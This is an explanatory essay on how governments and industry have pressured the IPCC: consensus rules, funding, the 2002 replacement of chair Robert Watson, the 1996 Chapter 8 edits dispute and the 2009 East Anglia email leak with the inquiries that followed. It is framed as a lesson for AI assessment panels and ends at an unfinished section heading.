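# Political pressure on the IPCC and other scientific assessment bodies, and what it shows about AI panels

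## How scientific assessment bodies work and where governments have a say

Scientific assessment bodies review the existing research on a question and summarise it for policymakers, but do no new research. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Its members are governments, and hundreds of unpaid scientists write its reports. Skodvin's *Origin and Design* traces early forms of scientific assessment to the nineteenth century, when vaccination was a major subject. By the late twentieth century, large international assessments also covered the ozone layer and the loss of biodiversity.

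A finding that fossil fuels are warming the planet strengthens the case for burning less of them. That could be expensive for some governments and companies, which gives them a reason to pressure the people who make the finding. The Intercept (2022) reported on a paper which found that US vested interests had targeted the IPCC since its inception. AI now has international scientific assessments too. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel). The UK had already commissioned a separate assessment of advanced AI after its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Governments and companies have a great deal at stake in what both find, so it matters what the IPCC's opponents have tried over nearly four decades and how well the IPCC has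 withstood it.

### One report from start to finish

The IPCC has 195 member countries, whose representatives make its major decisions in a meeting called the Plenary. It produces one full set of reports in each assessment cycle, which lasts five to seven years. The current cycle is the seventh, known as AR7. Three working groups write the main volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions.

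Each cycle starts with governments electing the Bureau, the scientists who lead the assessment: the IPCC chair and vice-chairs, and the co-chairs and vice-chairs of each working group. For AR7, governments held the election in July 2023 and chose Jim Skea of the UK as chair, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), one of a series of reports from inside the closed meetings. The vote has lasting effects because Bureau members choose the people who plan and write the IPCC's reports. A Bureau member may also bring a representative of their government to Bureau sessions.

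Under Appendix A to the IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013), a report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, accredited observer organisations and Bureau members nominate the participants, and the working group's Bureau selects them. The Plenary then decides whether to produce the report and agrees its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

Governments use this stage to argue about what the report will discuss. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the words "fossil fuel" in an outline, according to *Governmental Approval*, a study of the IPCC's dealings with its members. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* reports that governments removed maladaptation (adaptation measures that backfire) and all references to law, including climate litigation, from the AR7 outlines, and weakened or cut references to the cost of inaction,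 subsidies and trade. It also notes that IPCC authors can still cover these topics where the research supports it. The volumes are still in draft, so nobody can yet measure the effect of these changes.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the working group's Bureau selects them and may add experts it knows from their publications. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, a spread of regions, a balance of men and women, and a mixture of newcomers and veterans. There should be at least one author from a developing country, and normally two or more. Governments therefore have more influence over who is considered than over who is selected. However, when the IPCC (2026) collected its leaders' views for a review of its rules, the chair reported "genuine confusion" over whether each working group's Bureau or the full Bureau is responsible for selection. Another Bureau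 member, Malak Nory, saw no inconsistency, saying that the working group selects and the full Bureau reviews and agrees.

The authors then draft without government involvement. Where competing views have significant scientific support, they must identify them and give the arguments. Review takes place in three rounds:

- Experts comment on the first draft, normally for eight weeks and ordinarily for no less than six.
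- Governments and experts comment on the second draft, and on a first version of the summary, for at least eight weeks. Each government sends a single combined set of comments.
- Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary.

Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who may not be authors or reviewers of the same material. Once the report is final, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so there is a written record of any change a government asked for during the formal reviews.

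The last step is endorsement by governments, which has three levels. *Approval*, the strictest, means that governments have discussed and agreed the text line by line. It applies to the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most officials read. *Adoption* is done section by section, and the IPCC uses it for the longer part of its Synthesis Report, the volume that brings together the findings of a whole assessment cycle. *Acceptance* applies to the full chapters and means that governments agree the text gives "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view", without having gone through it line by line.

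Governments approve the summary line by line in a working group session open to all member governments. The co-chairs present the draft, and the session should consult the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapter teams, to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. The Plenary then accepts the result but cannot alter it. The chapters remain the responsibility of their authors, and the full report carries a notice on its cover that governments have accepted it "but not approved in detail".

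Negotiated wording can reach the chapters in one way. Once the chapters have been accepted, their authors may make substantive changes only where needed for consistency with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing. This is sensible, because two parts of one report should not contradict each other, but it also means that a sentence governments negotiated can require an edit to text that scientists wrote. Governments have good reason to care about such sentences. *Politics of Approval* points out that they appear in ministers' speeches, press coverage and climate negotiations, and that the political struggle is most visible in the approval session.

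### How governments decide

The rule for all of these decisions is Principle 10 of the IPCC's *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (2013). Governments "shall use all best endeavours to reach consensus", which in practice means that they decide when no member formally objects. If the body concerned judges consensus impossible, what happens next depends on the kind of decision:

- For a report, members explain their differing views and can have them recorded. Scientific differences go into the document itself, and differences over policy or procedure into the record of the meeting.
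- For a procedural issue, members decide under the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), one of the IPCC's two parent bodies. Those regulations provide for voting.

On a plain reading, the clause gives no single government a veto. A report can go ahead with an objection on record, and a procedural dispute can go to a vote. In June 2025, Skea showed the clause on a slide headed "consensus may not always be possible", in a talk published by ENSSER (2025), a European scientists' network.

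In practice, however, when most governments agreed on a faster timetable for AR7 in January 2024, a few "strenuously objected" and blocked the decision, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC: Governments split on 'accelerated' climate reports* describes. In the 2026 review of the rules, working group co-chair Robert Vautard and the French government said that the IPCC has no mechanism for deciding report timelines. Saudi Arabia and Norway replied that consensus was "a red line" and that the matter was outside the Bureau's mandate. Another Bureau member, Şiir Kılkış, called for a plan in case governments fail to reach consensus on a summary, because the rules contain none.

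Part of the difficulty is that Principle 10 requires the body itself to judge that consensus is impossible, but includes no method for doing so. If members treat that judgement as another decision that needs consensus, a government that expects to lose a vote can prevent the vote, even though the written rules allow one.

Governments even dispute how to record who objected. At the March 2026 session in Bangkok, Germany and France wanted meeting reports to identify which countries had taken which positions. Saudi Arabia opposed giving the number of speakers on each side. India argued that when decisions are made by consensus, it does not matter how many countries spoke for or against a position. The governments could not reach consensus, so they put off approving the reports of their three previous sessions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

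### Who pays

The IPCC has little money of its own. Its parent bodies, the WMO and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), jointly set up a trust fund for it (IPCC, 1996) and also provide two senior posts in its secretariat. Contributions to the fund are voluntary, and no rule sets how much each country should pay. Climate Home News' *EU and others to fill UN climate science funding gap* reported in the late 2010s that only 32 of the 195 members had ever given money.

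The IPCC's *Resource Mobilization* (2024) put the cost of the whole AR7 cycle at about 71 million Swiss francs. Income is running well below the pace needed to cover that. The IPCC secretariat (2026) reported in a fundraising paper that, on preliminary figures, the IPCC received 3.8 million francs in contributions in 2025 and spent 6.9 million, and its cash balance fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. If contributions stay at that level and spending follows existing plans, the fund will be empty by the end of 2028, before the cycle is complete.

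Most of the fund pays for people from developing countries and economies in transition to attend meetings, so a shortage affects those countries most. The secretariat's most severe savings plan would move every meeting online from 2027. Governments already held a session by video in December 2026. More than 30 African countries had warned of unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief (*Q&A*, 2026) that fewer than ten African countries could take part.

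Individual governments, usually those of the co-chairs, fund the technical support units, the paid staff who run each working group, directly rather than through the trust fund. In 2019 the funders were France, Germany, India, Japan, Peru, South Africa and the UK, according to the programme and budget of the IPCC (2019). The IPCC (2025) listed twelve countries in the equivalent document, including China, Norway, Pakistan and the United States. This arrangement saves the trust fund a large expense, but it makes the daily work of a working group dependent on the decisions of a few governments.

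Governments must also agree the budget in the Plenary before anyone can spend the money. Without that agreement, the secretariat "is not allowed to use the money it has", the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert wrote after the December session. A country that has never paid into the fund can therefore help block spending from it. At that session, governments agreed a partial budget for 2027, weeks before the old one ran out.

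### Why governments have this role

Governments did not have to be given this role. They had no comparable part in large scientific assessments before 1988, and many people thought then, as many do now, that science and politics should be kept separate.

In 1986 the WMO, UNEP and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up the IPCC's immediate predecessor, an advisory group on greenhouse gases to which each appointed two experts. One close observer said the six were like "a group of private consultants" to the heads of the three organisations, and UNEP, the WMO and the United States all thought the group lacked the standing the issue required. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and a leading figure in those early assessments, argued for a broader body, telling a sceptical colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists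 and policymakers had taken no part. If governments shared in the work, they would find it harder to dismiss the result.

The United States had further motives. Its agencies disagreed about how serious the problem was, and the Department of Energy had rejected the report of an influential 1985 conference in Villach, Austria, because government officials had not prepared it. The compromise was an "intergovernmental mechanism". Skodvin thinks Washington probably also wanted more control over any discussion of policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* says the Reagan administration feared strong statements from independent scientists and preferred a body under government representatives. According to Hughes, the political scientist Peter Haas also sees the IPCC as an attempt by governments to gain control over the scientists.

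The early record partly supports the sceptics. The United States chaired the first working group on response strategies and reportedly used the position to argue that further action was not urgent. But governments gain both ownership and control by taking part, so the two are hard to separate. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, said the IPCC's intergovernmental form had educated many officials about the problem and made them more ready to negotiate.

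Giving governments a say also opened a direct channel for political influence, or at least for the suspicion of it. The IPCC has responded with increasingly detailed rules, which have made each assessment slower and more complicated. Companies have no seat in the Plenary, but they can lobby the governments that do, and experts sympathetic to them can submit review comments like anyone else. Opponents can also work outside the procedure, by attacking scientists in public or shutting down an assessment in their own country.

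Six kinds of pressure stand out, the most recent being the dispute over the timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa session reports that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the volumes of the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report (AR7) should appear.

| Point of pressure | What opponents can do | Where it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Election of the chair | Back a rival candidate | Replacement of Robert Watson, 2002 |
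| Reputation of the authors | Accuse them of misconduct, or expose their private records | Attacks of 1996; leaked emails of 2009 |
| Wording of the summary | Object to sentences during line-by-line approval | IPCC approval sessions |
| Timetable and budget | Withhold consensus | AR7, 2024 to 2026 |
| Staff, money and membership | Withdraw them | United States, 2025 and 2026 |
| National assessments | Close or replace them | Assessments under a single government |

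## Replacing the chair: Robert Watson in 2002

The chair is the IPCC's most visible figure. In April 2002 governments voted out the chair, Robert Watson, and chose Rajendra Pachauri of India. Fourteen months earlier, the oil company ExxonMobil had asked the White House whether the United States could have Watson replaced. The documents only partly support the accounts that attribute his defeat to the company.

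### Watson and the 2001 report

Watson, a British-born atmospheric chemist, had worked in the Clinton White House and was chief scientist at the World Bank. He had been the IPCC's unpaid chair since 1996. Under him the IPCC completed its Third Assessment Report in September 2001. The report found "new and stronger evidence" that human activities had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and projected a further rise of 3 to 10 degrees Fahrenheit (about 2 to 6 degrees Celsius) by the end of the century. The Bush administration asked the US National Academy of Sciences to check the IPCC's conclusions, and the Academy reaffirmed them, according to *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002), a press release from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group.

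These findings were awkward for President Bush, who in 2001 rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting emissions. Watson was also outspoken. In July 2001 he told UN delegates that the question was how much the climate would change, not whether it would. DeSmog's *That Time When an IPCC Report Clashed with ExxonMobil's Climate Denial* (2015) quotes him as calling decarbonisation of the energy system "the only long-term solution". The IPCC's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, so a remark like that gave his critics something to object to.

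Watson's admirers valued his skill in the approval sessions. Manfred Treber of the environmental group Germanwatch, who attended the 2002 election, recalled in *Neuer IPCC-Vorsitzender gewählt* that when countries with oil interests, such as Saudi Arabia, attacked a sentence, Watson could nearly always offer alternative wording. In Treber's account, this largely kept them from weakening the summary further.

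### The ExxonMobil memo

On 6 February 2001, less than three weeks after Bush took office, Randy Randol of ExxonMobil's Washington office faxed 18 pages to John Howard at the White House Council on Environmental Quality. The first four pages were a memo, *Global Climate Science-Issues for 2001* (2001), in which Randol described Watson as "hand picked by Al Gore" and accused him of using the media to promote a "personal agenda". He noted that Watson's term would end with the Third Assessment Report unless governments extended it. He then asked, in the line that made the memo famous, "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?"

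Randol put this as a question and did not repeat it among his four recommendations, which were to:

- keep "Clinton/Gore proponents" out of decisions at IPCC meetings, and put John Christy and Richard Lindzen, two scientists critical of mainstream climate science, in charge of the US scientific input
- ask for a delay of at least 30 days to the IPCC's April 2001 meeting
- ask for a delay of 30 to 45 days to all action on the Third Assessment Report, including the release of Watson's draft Synthesis Report
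- explore borrowing Harlan Watson, a congressional science aide, to work with the new team.

He also asked whether the White House had removed two officials, Rosina Bierbaum and Michael MacCracken, from "positions of influence", and proposed replacing a third, the diplomat Jeffrey Miotke.

The company got some of what it wanted. All three officials had left their posts, or were about to, by September 2002, when MacCracken wrote to ExxonMobil's board. In the letter, which the Government Accountability Project published as *Michael MacCracken's 2002 letter to the ExxonMobil board of directors*, he said that Miotke had been "essentially harassed out". But he was not surprised that the new administration had not renewed Bierbaum's appointment, and his own assignment ended when the assessment he coordinated was finished. Harlan Watson went on to lead the US delegation at the 2002 election, although,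 according to Randol's memo, he was already in line for a senior State Department job. The company did not get the delay it wanted to the Synthesis Report. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 September 2001* (2001) records that governments met to complete it on the dates given in the memo.

### Washington changes candidate

India nominated Pachauri in September 2001. He was an engineer and economist who ran the Tata Energy Research Institute in New Delhi and was already an IPCC vice-chair. Giles (2002) reported that his was the only nomination to have arrived by the deadline of 15 March 2002. The United States had not put Watson forward. The IPCC's deputy secretary said there was no clear procedure for nominations and that the secretariat might accept more until the vote.

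The public learned of the US position on 2 April, when *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel* (Revkin, 2002) reported in the New York Times that the administration wanted Watson out after a year of urging from energy industry lobbyists. Several lobbyists for energy companies and carmakers were due to meet senior State Department officials that afternoon to press for Pachauri. One said that industry had to choose between two candidates and should not choose Watson. Ralph Cicerone, who had chaired the National Academy's review of the IPCC, had asked the department to keep supporting Watson, or at least to back another atmospheric scientist.

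The State Department endorsed Pachauri later the same day. In its statement, reproduced in the department's *NOAA Scientist Nominated to Climate Change Post* (2002), it stressed that he would be the first chair from a developing country. It also nominated Susan Solomon, a US government scientist famous for her work on the Antarctic ozone hole, as co-chair of the working group on physical science. It did not mention Watson. On 3 April NRDC published the ExxonMobil memo, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. White House officials told Revkin that the memo had not affected their decisions about the panel.

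### The vote in Geneva

Watson was confident. Each country had one vote, and he told the Guardian that developed and developing countries had sent him messages of support (Brown 2002, *Oil Giant Bids to Replace Climate Expert*). European and other countries nominated him when his own government did not. José Goldemberg of Brazil entered the race in the week of the election.

Until then, governments had always chosen the chair by consensus, so they had to improvise, and many delegations complained that the election rules were unclear. They spent much of the first two days, 17 and 18 April, on the make-up and powers of a nomination committee, including whether it could consider two co-chairs instead of a single chair. The UK tried at the last minute to arrange for Watson and Pachauri to share the post. Dickson (2002) reported that the United States rejected the idea. John Houghton, a British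 scientist who had recently stepped down as a working group co-chair, said that the arrangement did not appeal to India, other developing countries or Pachauri.

On the morning of 19 April, Portugal, Germany and the UK asked for a break to consult before the vote. Saudi Arabia objected, and Sudan insisted that voting had already begun. An Argentine delegate threatened to have the presiding officer removed if he did not rule on the request, and a Saudi delegate countered with a motion that he later withdrew. The delegates broke for lunch and voted by secret ballot that afternoon, and officials destroyed the ballot papers after the count. The IPCC's *Draft Report of the Nineteenth Session* (2003) records 76 votes for Pachauri, 49 for Watson and 7 for Goldemberg, with one invalid ballot.

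### How far industry was responsible

The US government decided to drop Watson, and the IPCC's members elected Pachauri. The evidence that industry influenced the US decision is fairly strong. ExxonMobil raised the idea in writing, lobbyists pressed it for a year, and the administration did what they wanted. *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades by Stressing Uncertainty* (Hasemyer and Cushman, 2015) states outright that the company persuaded the White House to block Watson's reappointment.

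The memo does not prove that, because it shows what ExxonMobil wanted but not why officials acted. The meeting of 2 April is also weaker evidence than it looks. NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002) says that the administration announced its decision immediately after closed-door talks with lobbyists. But Revkin's article, published before the meeting, had already reported that the State Department had chosen not to renominate Watson and was leaning towards an Indian candidate, so the meeting could at most have confirmed the choice.

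The official explanation is also incomplete. Harlan Watson told reporters that the United States had not been against Robert Watson, only for Pachauri, and that it was time to give developing countries a chance, according to CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*. Two weeks earlier, an unnamed US official had said the administration was "unhappy with Watson", the Mail & Guardian's *Don't like the message?* (2002) reported. The US may still have sincerely wanted to support a developing country.

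The administration also had its own motives for replacing Watson, who had served under Clinton and had criticised Bush's response to global warming. Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) says the administration acted on the advice of the fossil fuel industry, but the IPCC delegates it cites gave three other reasons for the US vote. It helped relations with India, let the United States claim to be supporting developing countries and, most important, meant that the IPCC would have less influence in US politics because its chair would not be American. An administration with these motives might have dropped Watson even if ExxonMobil had never written. Six days after the vote, Lord Whitty, a UK government minister, accepted in the House of Lords that ExxonMobil had objected to Watson and had told the White House so, but said he had no way of knowing whether this was crucial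 (Hansard, 2002).

The second decision is harder to blame on industry. Pachauri won by 27 votes, and the United States had only one. Even with all seven of Goldemberg's votes, Watson would have needed eleven countries to switch from Pachauri. India had nominated Pachauri months before the US position became public, and Pachauri said he learned of American support from the media. Japan and the developing countries sided with him, while Europe and nearly all other industrialised countries backed Watson. During the session Treber heard that most of Africa was behind Pachauri. Whitty, whose government had supported Watson, thought the majority probably reflected the wish for a chair from a developing country.

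The US government may still have influenced other votes. NRDC says that lobbyists for ExxonMobil and the electricity company Southern worked with members of the oil exporters' group OPEC in Geneva to assemble the majority. Saudi Arabia's resistance to a break fits that account, but NRDC had campaigned for Watson, and the secret ballot makes the claim almost impossible to check. If the US had supported Watson, a shared chair might also have been easier to negotiate. Industry lobbying probably contributed to Watson's loss of US support, but developing countries' desire for a chair from a developing country probably contributed more to his defeat.

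### What the replacement achieved

Anyone who hoped for a less troublesome IPCC under Pachauri was disappointed. He was a known supporter of the Kyoto treaty, as Lewis pointed out before the election, and soon after winning he told Physics Today that the world needed to go "far beyond" the emission cuts it required. Some of Watson's supporters had feared that Pachauri would make the IPCC less troublesome, and one member of the House of Lords noted that the scientific press had called him a "foot dragger" on Kyoto.

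He did change the emphasis. As a candidate, he had argued in TERI's *Climate change* (2002) that the IPCC should pay more attention to regional impacts and to the economics of cutting emissions and adapting. He also planned to delegate more than Watson, who was known for being hands-on. MacCracken found it odd that people who wanted the IPCC to concentrate on science and its uncertainties had supported an economist.

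The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, was firmer than the one produced under Watson. It called the warming of the climate "unequivocal" and judged it "very likely" (a probability above 90 per cent) that greenhouse gases from human activities had caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. The equivalent judgement in 2001 had been "likely" (above 66 per cent). Solomon, the US nominee, co-chaired the working group responsible. The evidence had grown since 2001, so the stronger wording is weak evidence about Pachauri's own influence, but it does show that removing a chair was not enough to soften the findings. That December the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, whose connection to Watson had been one of Randol's complaints.

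Watson also remained prominent. Giles reported that within weeks he was working on a feasibility study for another international advisory body. He later became chief scientific adviser to the UK environment department, and from 2016 to 2019 he chaired IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity. In 2019, IPBES warned that about a million species faced extinction.

Conservation groups said the replacement had brought politics into what should be an impartial scientific body, and Dickson reported concern that it threatened the consensus Watson had held together between rich and poor countries.

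### Electing the chair since 2002

Governments agreed at the same session that they needed clear election rules well before the next vote, and they adopted them in 2006. *Summary of the 59th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Davenport and Gutiérrez, 2023) describes the current rules. Countries should nominate candidates at least a month ahead, though they can still do so from the floor, and each nominee must submit a conflict-of-interest form. Voting is secret, and a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes. If nobody reaches that, the top two go to a run-off, where a tie is settled by drawing lots. Each region also has a maximum number of seats on the Bureau.

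Watson is still the only sitting chair to have lost an election. Governments re-elected Pachauri in 2008, and he stayed on through allegations against him in 2010 before resigning in February 2015. Six candidates competed to succeed him that October, and Hoesung Lee of South Korea beat Jean-Pascal van Ypersele of Belgium by 78 votes to 56 in a run-off, according to the IPCC (2015). In 2023 Jim Skea beat Thelma Krug of Brazil by 90 to 69, also in a run-off, the IPCC announced.

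The post is an easy target because opponents know when the term ends, as Randol did, and need only a majority, whereas most other IPCC decisions require consensus. The ballot is also secret, so a government can vote against a chair without defending its choice. A chair who wants a second term needs votes from governments that may have disliked the last report, and so has a reason to be cautious in public.

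The IPCC has only one chair, which made matters worse in 2002 because governments could not both keep Watson and give the post to a developing country. The working groups avoid this problem because each has two co-chairs, at least one from a developing country.

But winning the chair gives limited control over the IPCC's work. According to Templeton and colleagues, Skea's election reflected a widespread wish for the IPCC to work quickly and contribute to the global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement. He has so far been unable to end the deadlock over the timetable.

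## Attacking the authors and their records: 1996, and the leaked emails of 2009

Accusing an author is easier than replacing a chair because it requires no votes. The accusers presented records of how scientists had worked, an edited draft in 1996 and private emails in 2009, as proof that the findings were false. Whether authors followed the rules does not determine whether they are right about the climate. But few readers can check a finding for themselves, so many judge it by whether they trust the people behind it.

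### The edits to Chapter 8

The IPCC's Second Assessment Report, published in June 1996, was the first to conclude that people were probably already changing the climate. Its summary said that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Edwards and Schneider (1997) point out in *The 1995 IPCC Report* that caveats take up three-quarters of the paragraph containing that phrase. Schneider, a climate scientist, took part in the events and publicly defended the IPCC report's authors, so the paper's account is well informed but not neutral.

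The evidence was in Chapter 8, whose lead author was Ben Santer, a specialist in climate statistics. Models driven by carbon dioxide alone had produced about 1°C of warming over the twentieth century, twice what thermometers showed. When modellers added sulphate aerosols, particles from burning coal and oil that cool the air beneath them, the geographical pattern fitted the observations much better, and the fit improved over time. On that evidence alone, there was still roughly a 10 per cent chance that the match was a coincidence. The chapter also relied on physical theory and records of past climate.

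In November 1995 delegates from 96 countries met in Madrid to approve the summary and accept the chapters. Saudi Arabia led the objections to Chapter 8, and Schneider recalled that its delegates often spoke soon after receiving notes from the representative of the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group. Kenya's only delegate proposed dropping the chapter. The chair told the critics to revise the text with the authors. Saudi Arabia sent nobody, but the Kenyan delegate took part, listened to the arguments and told the full meeting that he no longer objected.

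Santer edited the chapter in early December. He clarified passages that reviewers had questioned, including some raised in Madrid, and removed a concluding summary because no other chapter had one. John Houghton, the working group's co-chair, authorised the changes. Nobody reviewed the chapter again, but the full IPCC accepted the report, including the revised chapter, in Rome later that month.

The following May the Global Climate Coalition circulated a nine-page comparison of the October draft and the published text, titled "Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'". According to RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, the coalition claimed that the authors had purged all scientific uncertainties from the chapter after Madrid. Energy Daily and the Washington Times repeated the charge within days. On 12 June the Wall Street Journal published *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz,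 1996). Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank sceptical of climate science. He quoted several deleted sentences, called the affair a "disturbing corruption of the peer-review process" and held Santer responsible. He had neither attended the meetings nor contacted Santer before publishing.

Santer and about 40 colleagues replied that IPCC rules had required the edits, because authors must respond to review comments. The IPCC's leaders cited the US government's review, which had asked that the chapter's authors "be prevailed upon to modify their text" after the Madrid discussion. In a separate letter, IPCC chair Bert Bolin called the allegations "completely unjustified", according to the Climate Files document collection *1996 GCC "The IPCC*.

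The defence was right on the main point but somewhat overstated. Edwards and Schneider found that the rules of the time neither allowed nor prohibited changes to a chapter after governments had accepted it, so the accusers' reading was not absurd. But no member government ever supported the complaint, which suggests that the authors had done what governments expected. The charge about the science was much weaker, because the published report still discussed the uncertainties often and at length. A Nature editorial called the coalition's analysis politically motivated and generally false, though it acknowledged that the edits might have subtly shifted the chapter towards the report's overall conclusions.

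Santer spent most of that summer answering the charges instead of doing research. The IPCC has since restricted changes to accepted chapters.

The attack came shortly before countries met in Geneva for climate talks, amid rumours that the United States would drop its opposition to binding emission targets. If the attack was meant to prevent that, it failed. On 17 July the US official Tim Wirth announced support for a "realistic but binding target" and quoted the IPCC report at length.

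### The emails from East Anglia

The Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia maintains one of the main records of global land temperature, and several of its scientists have written for the IPCC. In November 2009, about three weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, somebody put more than 1,000 of the unit's emails online, along with many other documents. The emails covered 13 years (Beament, 2010, *Climategate scientists' honesty not in doubt, says review*). Police later concluded that the material had come from a sophisticated attack from outside the university, but they closed the case in 2012 without identifying a culprit.

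Three passages in the emails caused most of the damage. In the most famous, from 1999, the CRU scientist Phil Jones wrote that he had used "Mike's Nature trick" to "hide the decline". Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote in the Washington Post that experts had manipulated data to hide a decline in global temperatures. There was no such decline when Jones wrote, since 1998 had been the warmest year on record.

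Jones was writing about tree rings. The density of wood in some northern forests follows thermometer readings well until about 1960, then falls while measured temperatures rise. For a graph on the cover of a WMO statement, he cut off the tree-ring series at that point and continued the line with thermometer data. "Mike" was Michael Mann of Penn State, who had plotted the two kinds of data together in a 1998 paper in Nature, and "trick" meant a neat technique.

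The graph still deserved criticism, because readers could not tell that one line combined two kinds of measurement. The mismatch also raises a fair scientific question, because if tree rings stopped tracking temperature after 1960, they might have failed to track it in earlier warm periods too. CRU scientists had discussed this problem in published papers, so they were not concealing it from other researchers. Thermometer records show the modern warming independently of tree rings.

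In the second passage, from 2004, Jones told Mann that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report "somehow", even if they had to redefine what counted as peer-reviewed literature. Jones was a coordinating lead author of the relevant chapter, so this sounded like a plan to abuse his position. In one of the papers, the sceptics Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels argued that economic development around weather stations had inflated the measured warming. The chapter's early drafts did not mention the paper. After reviewers objected, the final version cited it and rejected its argument, though McKitrick complained that it did so without evidence. The email shows Jones's hostility to the paper, but the review process prevented the exclusion he had talked about.

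In the third passage, from 2008, Jones asked Mann to delete emails about the 2007 IPCC report after a member of the public had requested correspondence about it. This passage is the hardest to defend, because no technical context makes it harmless. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said that the university had not dealt with the request as the law required, but that the time limit for prosecution had passed.

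Even this showed only that Jones wanted to avoid disclosure, but some politicians drew a much larger conclusion. Shortly before Copenhagen, Saudi Arabia's chief climate negotiator said in an interview that the emails showed there was no relationship between human activities and climate change. The emails did not show this, and the unit's temperature record was only one part of the evidence for human-caused warming. But "hide the decline" was easy to repeat, and explaining it correctly took a paragraph about wood density. The inquiries took months longer, and in January 2010 the IPCC also had to admit an error about Himalayan glaciers in its 2007 report.

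### What the inquiries examined and found

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported first, in March 2010. It focused on the accusations against Jones and the university's handling of information requests. The committee found that Jones's scientific reputation remained intact and saw no reason to doubt the consensus on global warming. It blamed the university for supporting a culture of withholding information, and said climate scientists should publish their raw data and computer code. With a general election approaching, the committee held only one day of hearings. One member, Graham Stringer, voted against the main conclusions.

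A panel under Lord Oxburgh, a geologist, followed in April. The university had set it up in consultation with the Royal Society to judge the integrity of the unit's research. Its seven members read 11 of the unit's papers and interviewed the scientists. They found no deliberate malpractice and described the researchers as dedicated if slightly disorganised. They were surprised, however, that work so dependent on statistics had not involved professional statisticians. The panel's task did not include judging whether the papers' conclusions were correct.

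The university's other inquiry, led by Sir Muir Russell, a retired civil servant, was the longest of the British inquiries. It covered the emails, the unit's handling of data and peer review, and its compliance with information law. To test the claim that CRU had manipulated or withheld essential temperature data, Russell's team downloaded station records from public sources and wrote its own code. Within two days the team had a result similar to the unit's.

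Russell reported in July that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. His team found nothing in their behaviour that might undermine the IPCC's conclusions, according to The Independent's *'Conspiracy theories finally laid to rest'*. But it judged the 1999 graph misleading and found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness", as the Associated Press (2010) reported. There was also evidence that people might have deleted emails to put them out of reach of later requests. According to the BBC (2010), the review advised the university that the requirements of information law "must not be seen as impositions".

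The unit had some reason to feel harassed. In July 2009 it received about 60 requests within days, many prompted by a sceptical blog. But it had already resisted reasonable requests for years, and its secrecy made outsiders more suspicious. The environmental writer George Monbiot called for Jones to resign when the story broke. He withdrew the call in *Filth and Fury* (Monbiot, 2010) because Jones had been "provoked beyond endurance", but still accused him of suppressing openness and possibly breaking the law.

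Penn State University examined four allegations against Mann. A first inquiry dismissed three, including falsifying data and deleting emails, for lack of credible evidence. A faculty committee then considered whether he had departed seriously from accepted research practice, and cleared him unanimously in mid-2010. It criticized him only for sharing colleagues' unpublished manuscripts without their express consent.

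Several US agencies looked at the emails too:

- The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed them in 2010, after opponents petitioned it to reconsider its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. It rejected all ten petitions.
- The Commerce Department's inspector general looked into the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), at the request of the Republican senator James Inhofe. The 2011 report found no evidence that NOAA had inappropriately manipulated data, but questioned how it had handled some information requests.
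- The National Science Foundation's inspector general closed an inquiry into Mann in 2011, having found no evidence of research misconduct.

Critics said the British inquiries were too narrow and too close to the people under investigation. In *Climategate Inquiries*, a report for the sceptical Global Warming Policy Foundation, Montford argued that all three were hurried and had unclear terms, and that too little care went into choosing balanced panels. Montford also objected that the Royal Society had let CRU suggest papers for Oxburgh's panel to read.

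Some of this criticism is fair. The university commissioned two of the three inquiries into itself, and neither was a full audit of the unit's science. The Commons committee had reservations about both when it returned to the subject in 2011, but it saw no reason to set aside their conclusions. The narrowness matters less for the American inquiries, because separate institutions ran them and at least one began at a hostile politician's request.

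An inquiry can clear a scientist of dishonesty, but showing whether the result is right takes an independent check. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had publicly criticised the "hide the decline" graph, led a new analysis of the temperature record using far more weather stations. A foundation of the oil billionaire Charles Koch paid for part of the work. In 2011 Muller's team reported land warming that closely matched the CRU record.

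### Effects on public trust

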